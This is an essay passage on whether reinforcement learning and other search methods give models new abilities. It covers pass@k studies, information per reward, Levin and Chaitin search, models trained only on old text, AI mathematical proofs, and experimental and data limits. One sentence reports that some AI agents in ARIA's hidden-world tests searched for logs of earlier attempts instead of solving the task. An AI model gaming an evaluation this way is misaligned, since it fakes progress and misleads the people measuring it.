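*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves success rates towards one half by changing where attempts start. If only one or two of eight attempts succeed, the model starts new attempts partway through a successful one, and if six or seven succeed, it starts them partway through a failed one. The training program adjusts how much of the earlier attempt is reused as the model improves. On a test of repairing real software, a model with 14 billion weights reached the usual method's best score in half the time, and one with 32 billion took about two thirds of the time.

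### Why a few bits can change a lot

The average of 0.011 bits per attempt already includes the large amount of information that a rare success provides. At a success rate of 1/1000, a pass provides about ten bits, but the model has to make about a thousand attempts to get one.

A better objection is that an attempt contains much more than its mark. As *bits per sample* points out, a founder whose company fails learns far more from the experience than the one bit that it failed. Language models learn less from their attempts, because the usual methods use only the marks to decide what to reinforce. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that without marks, a model's own attempts contain no useful signal for improving at the task. Still, the computation used to write an attempt may produce a method that the model would rarely find, and a pass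 then reinforces the whole method, however many tokens it takes to write down.

The number of bits a reward conveys doesn't limit how much a model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about the verifier, but notes that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative explanation for why reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. Training on text provides a huge number of bits, but most concern details that have little to do with any particular task, while every reward is about the task itself. Even on this account, rewards provide far too few bits to teach a model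 language from scratch.

A strong base model also has less to learn. If it already uses a good method in one attempt out of 100, training needs only about 6.6 bits to single that method out.

Morris and colleagues tested how small a change can improve a network. They froze a model with 7 billion weights and used marks to train just 13 numbers, 208 bits in total, that adjusted it along fixed random directions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised it to only 83 percent. Part of the gain may come from presenting answers properly, since the untrained model scored 88 percent on the same problems in a different set-up. But 196 trained numbers also gave 87 percent of the full improvement on six mathematics tests, most of them harder. Since 208 bits can't hold much mathematics, nearly all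 of the skill must have been in the base model already.

### When more attempts favour the base model

Researchers give a model many attempts at a problem to find out whether it can solve the problem at all. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent.

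Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, and its pass@256 is nearly 100 percent. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never solve the second, both figures become 50 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at *k* = 1, but their base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

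Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one properly reasoned attempt for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern also held on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing.

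The training method helps explain the result. If a model never writes a correct solution during training, the verifier never rewards one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the formula for a common method, which subtracts the average mark for a group of attempts from each attempt's mark. If every attempt fails, every difference is zero and the marks don't change the weights, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. Training can also make rare solutions disappear, because probabilities must add up to 1 and making some solutions more likely makes others less likely.

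By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the score at every *k* they tested, which makes sense because those solutions come from outside the model being trained.

### A few decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in an answer the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from. The training raised a 4-billion-weight base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing these tokens, at about 4 percent of positions, raised pass@1 to 18.4 percent, which was nine tenths of the improvement from training.

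Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, raised its score to 13.2 percent. The trained model also had a habit of writing "Wait", but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points cut the score to 4.5 percent. Three quarters of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful answers were ordinary words. The benefit seems to depend on making the right choice at the right point, which simple rules did not reproduce.

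The borrowed tokens are few only relative to the length of the answer, since 4 percent of an average answer is about 250 tokens. Each borrowed token also changes what the base model writes next, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

In a separate run with more attempts, Zhang and colleagues got these results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
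| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears at 256 attempts, as in the earlier study. The combination keeps most of the gain at one attempt and does better at 256, so the trained model's choices can be useful even on problems it doesn't solve alone. However, the combination's lead over the base model at 256 attempts is not statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never write.

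### Evidence that training can go further

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Cai and colleagues tried to make the hardest problems usable for training. In each of three rounds, they gave the learner 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. A stronger model wrote solutions to about 20 of these problems, and the learner trained on those solutions before reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

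Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of them. The base models would probably have solved some of those with another 256 attempts, and the trained models also failed 38 problems that their base models had solved. More importantly, the written solutions came from a stronger model, so the experiment shows that a little outside help can restart stalled reinforcement learning, but not that marks alone would have been enough.

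In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models only on single steps. They invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rules, including one based on the turns of a Rubik's cube and one in which opposite knitting instructions cancel out. The models practised combining two symbols and received a mark for each answer. The test problems required two to five of these steps in a row, which the models had never practised.

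Of the test problems that the base models failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent became solvable at least one time in eight after training, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time completes five steps in a row only 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). Raising the success rate on each step to 70 percent raises the rate for all five to 17 percent. Some models got worse at individual steps that they had previously done well.

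Wang and colleagues call the multi-step successes a new capability, but whether they count as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A model with a 0.24 percent success rate has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91 percent chance in 1,000.

### When both sides can be right

Suppose a problem takes three steps, and a model gets each one right once in 100 tries. It gets all three right together once in a million attempts. If the verifier checks only the final answer, the model needs about a million attempts to get its first reward. If it can practise each step separately, it needs about 100 tries for each, or 300 in all. Learning a step usually takes more than one success, which increases both figures. Once the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem 73 percent of the time.

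Both approaches require the same amount of information. A success with a probability of one in a million carries about 20 bits, and three successes with a probability of one in 100 carry about 6.6 bits each. Separate practice is faster because each mark carries an average of 0.08 bits, compared with 0.00002.

Someone who tests the base model with 256 attempts will almost certainly conclude that it can't solve the problem and that training on the steps added a new ability. With three million attempts, the base model would have a 95 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, and the same training would seem only to have made an existing ability reliable. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is more useful in practice, because nobody can make three million attempts at every problem, and often nobody could pick out the correct attempt.

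The two sides have also studied different kinds of training. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that had received marks only for final answers on a fixed set of problems, where a model that succeeds once in a million attempts gets practically no correct answers to learn from. Wang and colleagues provided the separate steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves that, in a simple model of reasoning as a chain of *H* steps, the number of attempts needed to learn from final marks grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ/*H*, but only slightly faster than *H* when individual steps are marked. For 30 steps, ignoring constants, that is tens of millions of attempts compared with a few hundred. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves a related result for rules that depend on only a few of many inputs. If the model gets only a final reward, the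 direction of the weight updates contains almost no information about which inputs matter.

Someone therefore has to supply the easier steps, unless the learner can find them itself, as systems that set their own problems try to do. AlphaZero does find them, which shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond what the starting model could produce in any feasible number of attempts. With about 30 legal moves in each position, its random first network had roughly one chance in 10⁵⁹ of finding a particular sequence of 40 good moves. AlphaZero could learn without first finding such a sequence because its opponent was equally weak and search gave it feedback on individual moves.

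The language-model experiments all used models with at most 32 billion weights, and they had no comparable source of easier steps unless the researchers provided one. Easier steps also help only if the model sometimes gets each one right. If a step requires an idea that the model can't represent, the model always fails at that step, and splitting up the problem doesn't change that.

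## Learning that changes the model itself

A learner whose model leaves out the right idea can't make up for the omission with more data. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A theory that starts with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero.

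Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green flashes. A learner considers only two theories. Theory A gives every flash an 80 percent chance of being red, and theory B gives it a 40 percent chance. A red-green pair then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under B, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.5. After 20 flashes, a learner that began with even odds is 98 percent sure of B. More flashes bring it closer to certainty, but it never learns to predict the next colour. If it had also considered the theory that the colours alternate, with a starting probability of one in a million, that theory's probability would have reached 76 percent after 20 flashes and over 99.9 percent after 30.

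The learner can't easily tell from the data that something is wrong. Under theory B, the alternating run has a probability of one in 1.6 million, which doesn't stand out because even a typical run of 20 colours has a probability of only about one in 700,000. Counting the colour changes would expose the problem, because 19 changes in a row are very unlikely under B. But the learner would have no reason to count them unless it already treated the order as possibly relevant.

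### Leaving room for unknown theories

Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested keeping some probability for the "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is true. A new theory then takes its starting probability from the catch-all. But the catch-all makes no definite predictions, so the learner can't use Bayes' rule to work out whether its probability should rise or fall.

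Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn answered in 2016 by leaving the catch-all's predictions unspecified and comparing only the theories that somebody has stated. That raises the question of how much credit a new theory deserves for fitting old data. After 20 flashes, one person might propose that the colours alternate, and another that the lamp was bound to show exactly those 20 colours and will be green from now on. Both theories fit those flashes perfectly. Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide later showed that the 2016 scheme can fail to settle on the true theory even after someone has proposed it, because rivals made to fit the past data can keep overtaking it. Their remedy limits the credit a new theory gets for data that came before it.

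A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good suggests how much probability to reserve for things not yet seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and eight of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 8 percent. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies this estimate to language models. A discovery is by definition absent from the training text, so it must come from the probability that a model gives to statements it has never seen. That probability also covers falsehoods, which are far more numerous than discoveries. The estimate measures how much is missing from the training text but doesn't help identify what is missing.

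### Including every program

The opposite approach is to include every program, as Solomonoff's learner does. No computer can run that learner, but in 1973 Leonid Levin described a related search that a computer can run if it can check whether a solution is correct.

Levin's search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the total time. If a program needs *t* steps to produce and check a solution, the search finds that solution after about 2^ℓ × *t* steps. If the program takes one second, the search takes about 12 days when the program is 20 bits long and about 4 × 10²² years when it is 100 bits long, which is about the length of a twelve-letter word.

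The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists who ignore constant factors call Levin's search optimal. If P = NP, it already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time wherever solutions exist, although the constant factor could make it too slow to be useful.

A class that contains every program avoids the problem of the missing theory but requires an exponential search, and it can still be unclear when to stop. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that see one example after another and revise their guess each time. A learner *identifies* the answer *in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

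Suppose a learner must identify a finite set of whole numbers, and the examples are its members in any order, with repeats. The learner always guesses the set of numbers seen so far. Once every member has appeared, the guess is correct and stays correct. But the learner can't know that this has happened, because after a thousand repeats of 3, 7 and 12 the next number may be 40.

Adding the set of all whole numbers to the possible finite sets makes it impossible for any learner to succeed on every set. A hostile teacher can show 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, then repeat 1 and 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. If the learner eventually guesses each finite set, the teacher ends up showing every whole number while the learner keeps changing its guess forever. If the learner never guesses one of these finite sets, it fails on that set. Examples of numbers outside the set would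 solve this problem. Gold's criterion has no deadline, so it tests only whether a learner eventually succeeds, not how fast.

### Search that keeps its gains

Levin's search starts from scratch on each problem. Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, compares this with a search that builds on earlier successes. In his toy model of evolution, an organism is a computer program, and its fitness is the whole number it prints. A mutation is any program that turns one organism into another, and shorter mutations are more likely. A mutant replaces its parent if it prints a larger number. The target is roughly the largest number that a program of *N* bits can print, which grows with *N* faster than any function a computer can calculate.

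Chaitin tracks progress with Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. A program that contains the first *N* bits of Ω can reach the target, apart from a small correction. Finding those bits works like the binary search for a cut-off. One mutation adds 1/2 to the current estimate of Ω, the next adds 1/4, then 1/8, and a mutant survives only if its estimate stays below Ω.

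If somebody applies the mutations in that order, *N* trials are enough. Blind search has to find a suitable *N*-bit program all at once, which takes about 2^*N* trials. In cumulative evolution, the mutations arrive at random, but successful ones are kept. The *k*th mutation is easy to describe, so finding it takes about *k* trials, or slightly more. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) describes the total for finding all *N* mutations in sequence as between quadratic and cubic in *N*.

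| Kind of search | Order of trials | *N* = 20 | *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | *N* | 20 | 100 |
| Cumulative, at random | between *N*² and *N*³ | 400 to 8,000 | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Blind | 2^*N* | 1 million | 10³⁰ |

These figures leave out constant factors. Chaitin has proved only that random evolution is at least this fast, not that it must be slower than directed evolution.

The model relies on an oracle that determines whether each mutant will ever stop, which no computer can work out in general. Each answer supplies one bit, and the bits of Ω can't be compressed, so even a perfect designer needs about *N* answers. All the organism's new knowledge comes from the oracle. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports a version for programs with a time limit, where the number of mutations also grows as *n*²(log *n*)². In that version,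 an ordinary computer with enough extra time could replace the oracle.

Cumulative search works by keeping partial successes, so it helps only on problems that have them. It doesn't help in the puzzle with 100 switches and one lamp, because a guess that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp no better than chance.

### Building a library of concepts

The time Levin's search takes depends on the length of the solution in the learner's language, and a learner can change its language. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solves small programming problems and looks for pieces that recur in its solutions. It names each useful piece so that later programs can call it in one step. After building a library of these pieces, it could find a program for sorting lists within ten minutes. That program contains 32 calls when written using only the functions DreamCoder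 started with, and the team estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

Every named piece expands into the original functions, so the library didn't let DreamCoder express anything new, but it made some programs much shorter. Choosing 32 calls from 16 functions takes 128 bits, while choosing five calls from 64 functions takes 30. However, each choice from 64 functions takes six bits instead of four, and useless entries slow down every later search.

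Earlier programs of this type stalled, the best known being Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. According to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), many researchers came to call the belief that a learning program could improve itself without limit a "bootstrap fallacy". AM began with simple ideas about sets and arrived at numbers and primes by altering short programs in the language Lisp, but then it stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that a small change to a Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics when the program is short, but seldom when it is long.

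Hall gives arguments on both sides. Chimpanzees learn, but they could never build a machine as clever as themselves, however much time they had, so a learner can have a ceiling. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow. On the other hand, evolution faced the same growing search as AM and should have stalled at single cells, yet it produced animals. Hall is most impressed by science, where individuals get stuck in their assumptions but the community tries many different biases and eventually replaces its basic theories.

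Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, but expects it to need a community of machines at the level of research scientists. That is a reasonable reading of the history, though it rests on one example. In 2007 automatic programming was one of AI's least developed fields, and Hall expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction has dated badly, since language models turned out to be good at programming early on.

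### Can a learner be both universal and efficient?

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues that it can't. A learner needs certain pieces of information about its surroundings, which Raj calls microconcepts, before it can learn a given set of goals efficiently. It can acquire missing ones only by changing itself blindly and testing the result. Raj puts the cost of that at

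½ × 2^*R* × κ × *C*²/*R*,

where *C* is the number of missing bits, *R* is the number that may have to change together before any improvement shows, and κ is the cost of testing, per bit. As in Chaitin's model, the cost grows with the square of the number of bits.

For a learner as capable as a person, Raj assumes 400 million missing bits, based on estimates of the useful information in human DNA. Raj also assumes that testing a finished learner takes 25 years. With *R* = 30, the testing would take 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years, or 170 million years for a population of a billion. Raj takes this as evidence against an AI that rapidly creates ever more powerful successors.

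The estimate depends almost entirely on *R*, which Raj chose to match the size of the population. With *R* = 10, the estimate falls by a factor of 350,000. Raj calls the principles behind the formula hypotheses and asks whether they might follow from P ≠ NP. The calculation also assumes a learner that starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model gets its microconcepts from human text, and its successor can copy them.

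*On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (Klimenko and Klimenko, 2020) gives a stricter impossibility result for competitive games like rock-paper-scissors, in which every strategy loses to some other. If two learning algorithms can read each other's code, neither can beat every opponent, because an opponent can run the first algorithm, see which strategy it picks and choose a strategy that beats it. Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors works in much the same way. Both arguments need an adversary designed to defeat the learner, and neither sets a limit on how fast a machine can learn physics.

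### Conjecture and explanation

Karl Popper thought it was a mistake to look for a method that leads from data to theories. From the 1930s on, he argued that theories are guesses, which observation can refute but can't produce. He also held that a universal law has a probability of zero because it covers infinitely many cases, which would mean that no amount of evidence could raise that probability.

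The physicist David Deutsch developed this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch wants explanations that are *hard to vary*. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a story about a different god with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the seasons, and few details of that explanation can change without making it fail.

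Popper is right that data alone don't produce theories, but that doesn't mean machines can't. Levin's search and Chaitin's mutations generate guesses and use a test to select among them, rather than deriving theories from data. Deutsch accepts that a computer could in principle create explanations, but thinks nobody yet knows how to write the program. Popper also gave laws about infinitely many cases zero probability, but such a law can have a short description, and Solomonoff's prior gives every such law a positive weight. That prior captures part of what Deutsch wants from an explanation, because an arbitrary detail makes a program longer without improving its predictions. It captures less of the difference between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, which predicted much the same things. The Popperian view doesn't settle how fast a machine can learn, which depends on how many bad guesses come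 before a good one.

Zahavy makes a modern version of the argument by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. *Deduction* applies a known rule, *induction* finds a rule that fits many cases, and *abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models do the first two but can't make the leap to new axioms, and uses general relativity as the test case. The small errors in Newton's theory gave little guidance, and curved geometry made physics more complicated before it made it simpler. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument from Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy is exchanged in amounts of *E* = *h*ν, which didn't fit classical mechanics.

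But the language physicists use to write theories can express ideas that break an existing theory's rules. Planck's formula breaks the rules of classical mechanics, yet it is a single multiplication that any physicist in 1850 could have written down. General relativity needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907 and turned to curvature in 1912. In 1913 Marcel Grossmann found almost the right quantity but rejected it because of a mistaken check against Newton's law, which delayed the theory by two years. Much of this looks like a search through ideas that physicists could already express. Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions of 1915, so the leap in dispute is the choice of those assumptions.

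### Models that know only the past

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing the leap directly by training a language model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. The first such tests have been discouraging. Michael Hla trained a model on pre-1900 text, and it came close to the idea of light quanta. According to 张, Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, a large hint towards general relativity, but it still failed most of the time.

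In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They suggest asking models like this to come up with later inventions, such as xerography or Turing's 1936 theory of computation, but so far report no results from doing so. They did test these models on writing Python, a language created about sixty years after the cutoff. Given some example programs and 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. All the correct answers were one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that shifts each letter forward five places and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

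Later text leaked into the model of Levine and colleagues, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model should be worse at predicting text about the events that happened after its cutoff. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that a model is free of later text, because the answer may come from a modern history book.

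Another approach is to disguise a known discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five pairs came from history, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether. The model chose correctly in 87 percent of trials when the names were visible and in 48 percent when they were disguised, about the same as guessing. It chose correctly in every relativity trial, disguised or not, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognizable even when the symbols are renamed. The test was small, with one modest model and 60 trials per condition, but it shows how easily memory can be mistaken for insight. Choosing between two explanations should also be easier than inventing one.

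Models may already know famous material from training, a problem that tests can avoid by using new or invented material. *InquiTree* (2026) found that AI research agents did worse on problems from papers published after the agents' training cutoffs. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, asks agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents searched for logs of previous attempts instead.

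### The proofs of 2026

Machines have done far better in mathematics. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, and Dan Kagan-Kans reports on it in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The Riemann hypothesis, the goal of Schaul's imagined program, was also proved with AI that month.

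Nobody knew these results before, but they follow from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, so a blind search through all possible proofs would have reached them eventually. Even a 1,000-bit proof is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many to search blindly, so the systems must have had concepts that made the right proofs much easier to find. Many of those concepts came from people. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accept the proof but object that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. People also supplied the question. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the original theory in 1954, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made its existence a prize problem in 2000.

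The proofs are therefore strong evidence that machines can search a very large space of consequences, and weaker evidence that they can choose new axioms for physics. They also count against the idea that a system trained on human text can only repeat what experts believe, because OpenAI's multiplication algorithm contradicted what most experts expected.

### Was the network's class ever the obstacle?

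A large network can probably represent ideas missing from its training text without a change to its design. Levine and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as their 1930 model on modern web text, and it was far better at Python. The older model's network could therefore have represented those programming skills, but training on old text led to different weights. Similarly, today's language models can explain general relativity and use it in calculations, so a network of the same design trained on text up to 1911 could also represent the theory with the right weights.

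Mullainathan and colleagues' failure to get Newton's law out of a network shows that a model able to represent an idea won't necessarily learn it. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa, the lead author of that research, as asking only whether models have made the leap from prediction to understanding "so far", not whether they can.

A model trained on old text lacks both a reasonable chance of producing the right idea and a way to recognise it. More attempts can make up for a small chance, but only if something picks out the successes, as a proof checker does in mathematics. A model trained on text up to 1911 would have had one good check on a new theory of gravity, the small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's equations reproduced in November 1915. But the proposed planet Vulcan, given the right size and position, would also have explained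 the shift, and only telescope observations could show that it wasn't there.

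## What only the world can teach, and how machines compare with people

Astronomers needed telescopes to settle whether Vulcan existed, and many other questions also require observation. Suppose chemists have made a new drug and want to know how many patients will recover. They can calculate part of the answer, such as whether the drug's molecule is likely to fit a certain protein. But recovery also depends on countless details of patients' bodies that nobody has measured. Like the sex of the third sibling, those facts have to come from observation, and the usual way to get the answer is to give patients the drug and see what happens.

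### What sets the pace of experiments

Some experiments take a fixed time. Suppose breeders test 15 levels of salt to find the saltiest soil in which a new wheat will grow. There are 16 possible answers, since the wheat may fail at every level. If the breeders plant one field a year, starting with the middle level and halving the range each time, they need four fields and four years. If they plant all 15 levels at once, they need one year. Choosing each experiment after seeing the last result saves fields but adds years, so breeders with plenty of land should plant every level at once. Even then, they have to wait for the first harvest. If the work has ten stages, each starting from plants produced in the previous one, it takes ten harvests.

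Results can also be noisy. Suppose 50 percent of patients recover without the drug and 55 percent with it. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 7 percentage points, which can easily hide the effect. With 10,000 in each group, the typical shift is still 0.7 points, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this drug's effect, and about 6,300 if the effect is half as large.

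AI research has the same problem. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models to find out how performance depends on model size and data. They reported that one result lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reanalysed 240 of the training runs and found a range about 50 times as wide. Achieving the precision DeepMind reported would take about 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. DeepMind's range was too narrow because its fitting software had stopped too early.

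Chaos limits prediction differently, by making small errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An error of 0.1 degrees today becomes 3.2 degrees after ten days. Thermometers ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week, and extending it by a month would require measurements about 33,000 times as accurate. A machine that knew the equations of the atmosphere perfectly and solved them instantly would have the same difficulty. It could still learn averages, such as the usual rainfall in June, and make a new forecast tomorrow from new measurements.

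### Better experiments and simulations

Careful planning can reduce the number of experiments needed. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares software with space probes. Software engineers experiment constantly because changes are easy to make. Probes are expensive, so engineers work hard to get them right the first time and fit as many experiments as they can on each one. The page argues that a clever enough reasoner could also work out how the world behaves from fewer experiments.

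*Limits to Learning* uses space travel to argue the opposite. The Moon landings succeeded because engineers had the budget to fail at building rockets until they had enough data, and because astronauts trained in simulators and experimental vehicles. Many Arctic explorers starved because they didn't know how to build igloos and hunt local animals as the Inuit did. Planning seems to replace experiments mainly where earlier experiments have already produced reliable knowledge. Engineers can plan a probe's path years ahead because astronomers have tested the laws of motion for centuries, but an untried drug has no such history of testing.

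Simulation can save many experiments too. Suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 works. A simulation that picks out 90 percent of the drugs that work and 1 percent of those that don't would reduce the average number of real tests per success from 1,000 to about 12, though each test would still take as long as before.

Running a simulation more times reduces the noise in its results but doesn't correct its mistakes. If a drug helps 2 percent of patients, but a faulty simulation puts the figure at 5 percent, averaging a million runs will still give an answer very close to 5 percent. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because its simulation follows the exact rules of the game. *Limits to Learning* points out that games, unlike reality, were designed to be simulations.

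Some facts don't exist until people act. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that no simulation can fully reproduce what customers in a market will choose, because they haven't chosen yet. Reed also thinks that most jobs have left little usable data behind. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. People have written plenty about negotiation, but there are few step-by-step records of people negotiating, so training on that writing is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

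Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that machines will need such data but predicts that they will get it quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. That might be plenty for a machine that learned as efficiently as a person, at least for tasks whose results appear within hours or days. But none of the four-month recordings would show how a decision turned out if its results took five years to appear.

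The two also disagree about whether AI companies could develop such an efficient learner inside a data centre. Reed doubts that the companies could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied supply of real problems. Forethought replies that learning methods transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method that trained it works for both games. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn string theory.

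### A lifetime of words

People are the best evidence that a learner can manage with much less data than language models use. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, that comes to about 200 million words. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much and possibly more than a million times.

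The comparison overstates the gap, because the two learners don't end up with the same skills. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model of 2024 knew about far more subjects than any one person. Much of the training data goes into that breadth. But Patel points out that models also need a lot of data to learn narrow skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of experience count as training.

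### How much would a bigger model help?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, compared with roughly 5 trillion weights in a leading model. DeepMind's 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after a model it produced, gives a way to estimate how much extra size could help. It fitted the formula

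*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little data.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Increasing *N* by 1 percent reduces the size term by about α percent of its value, and the matching cut in *D* raises the data term by about β percent of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, so

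α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β.

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β.

With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to (1 + β/α) times its old value without making the loss any worse, so the amount of data can fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

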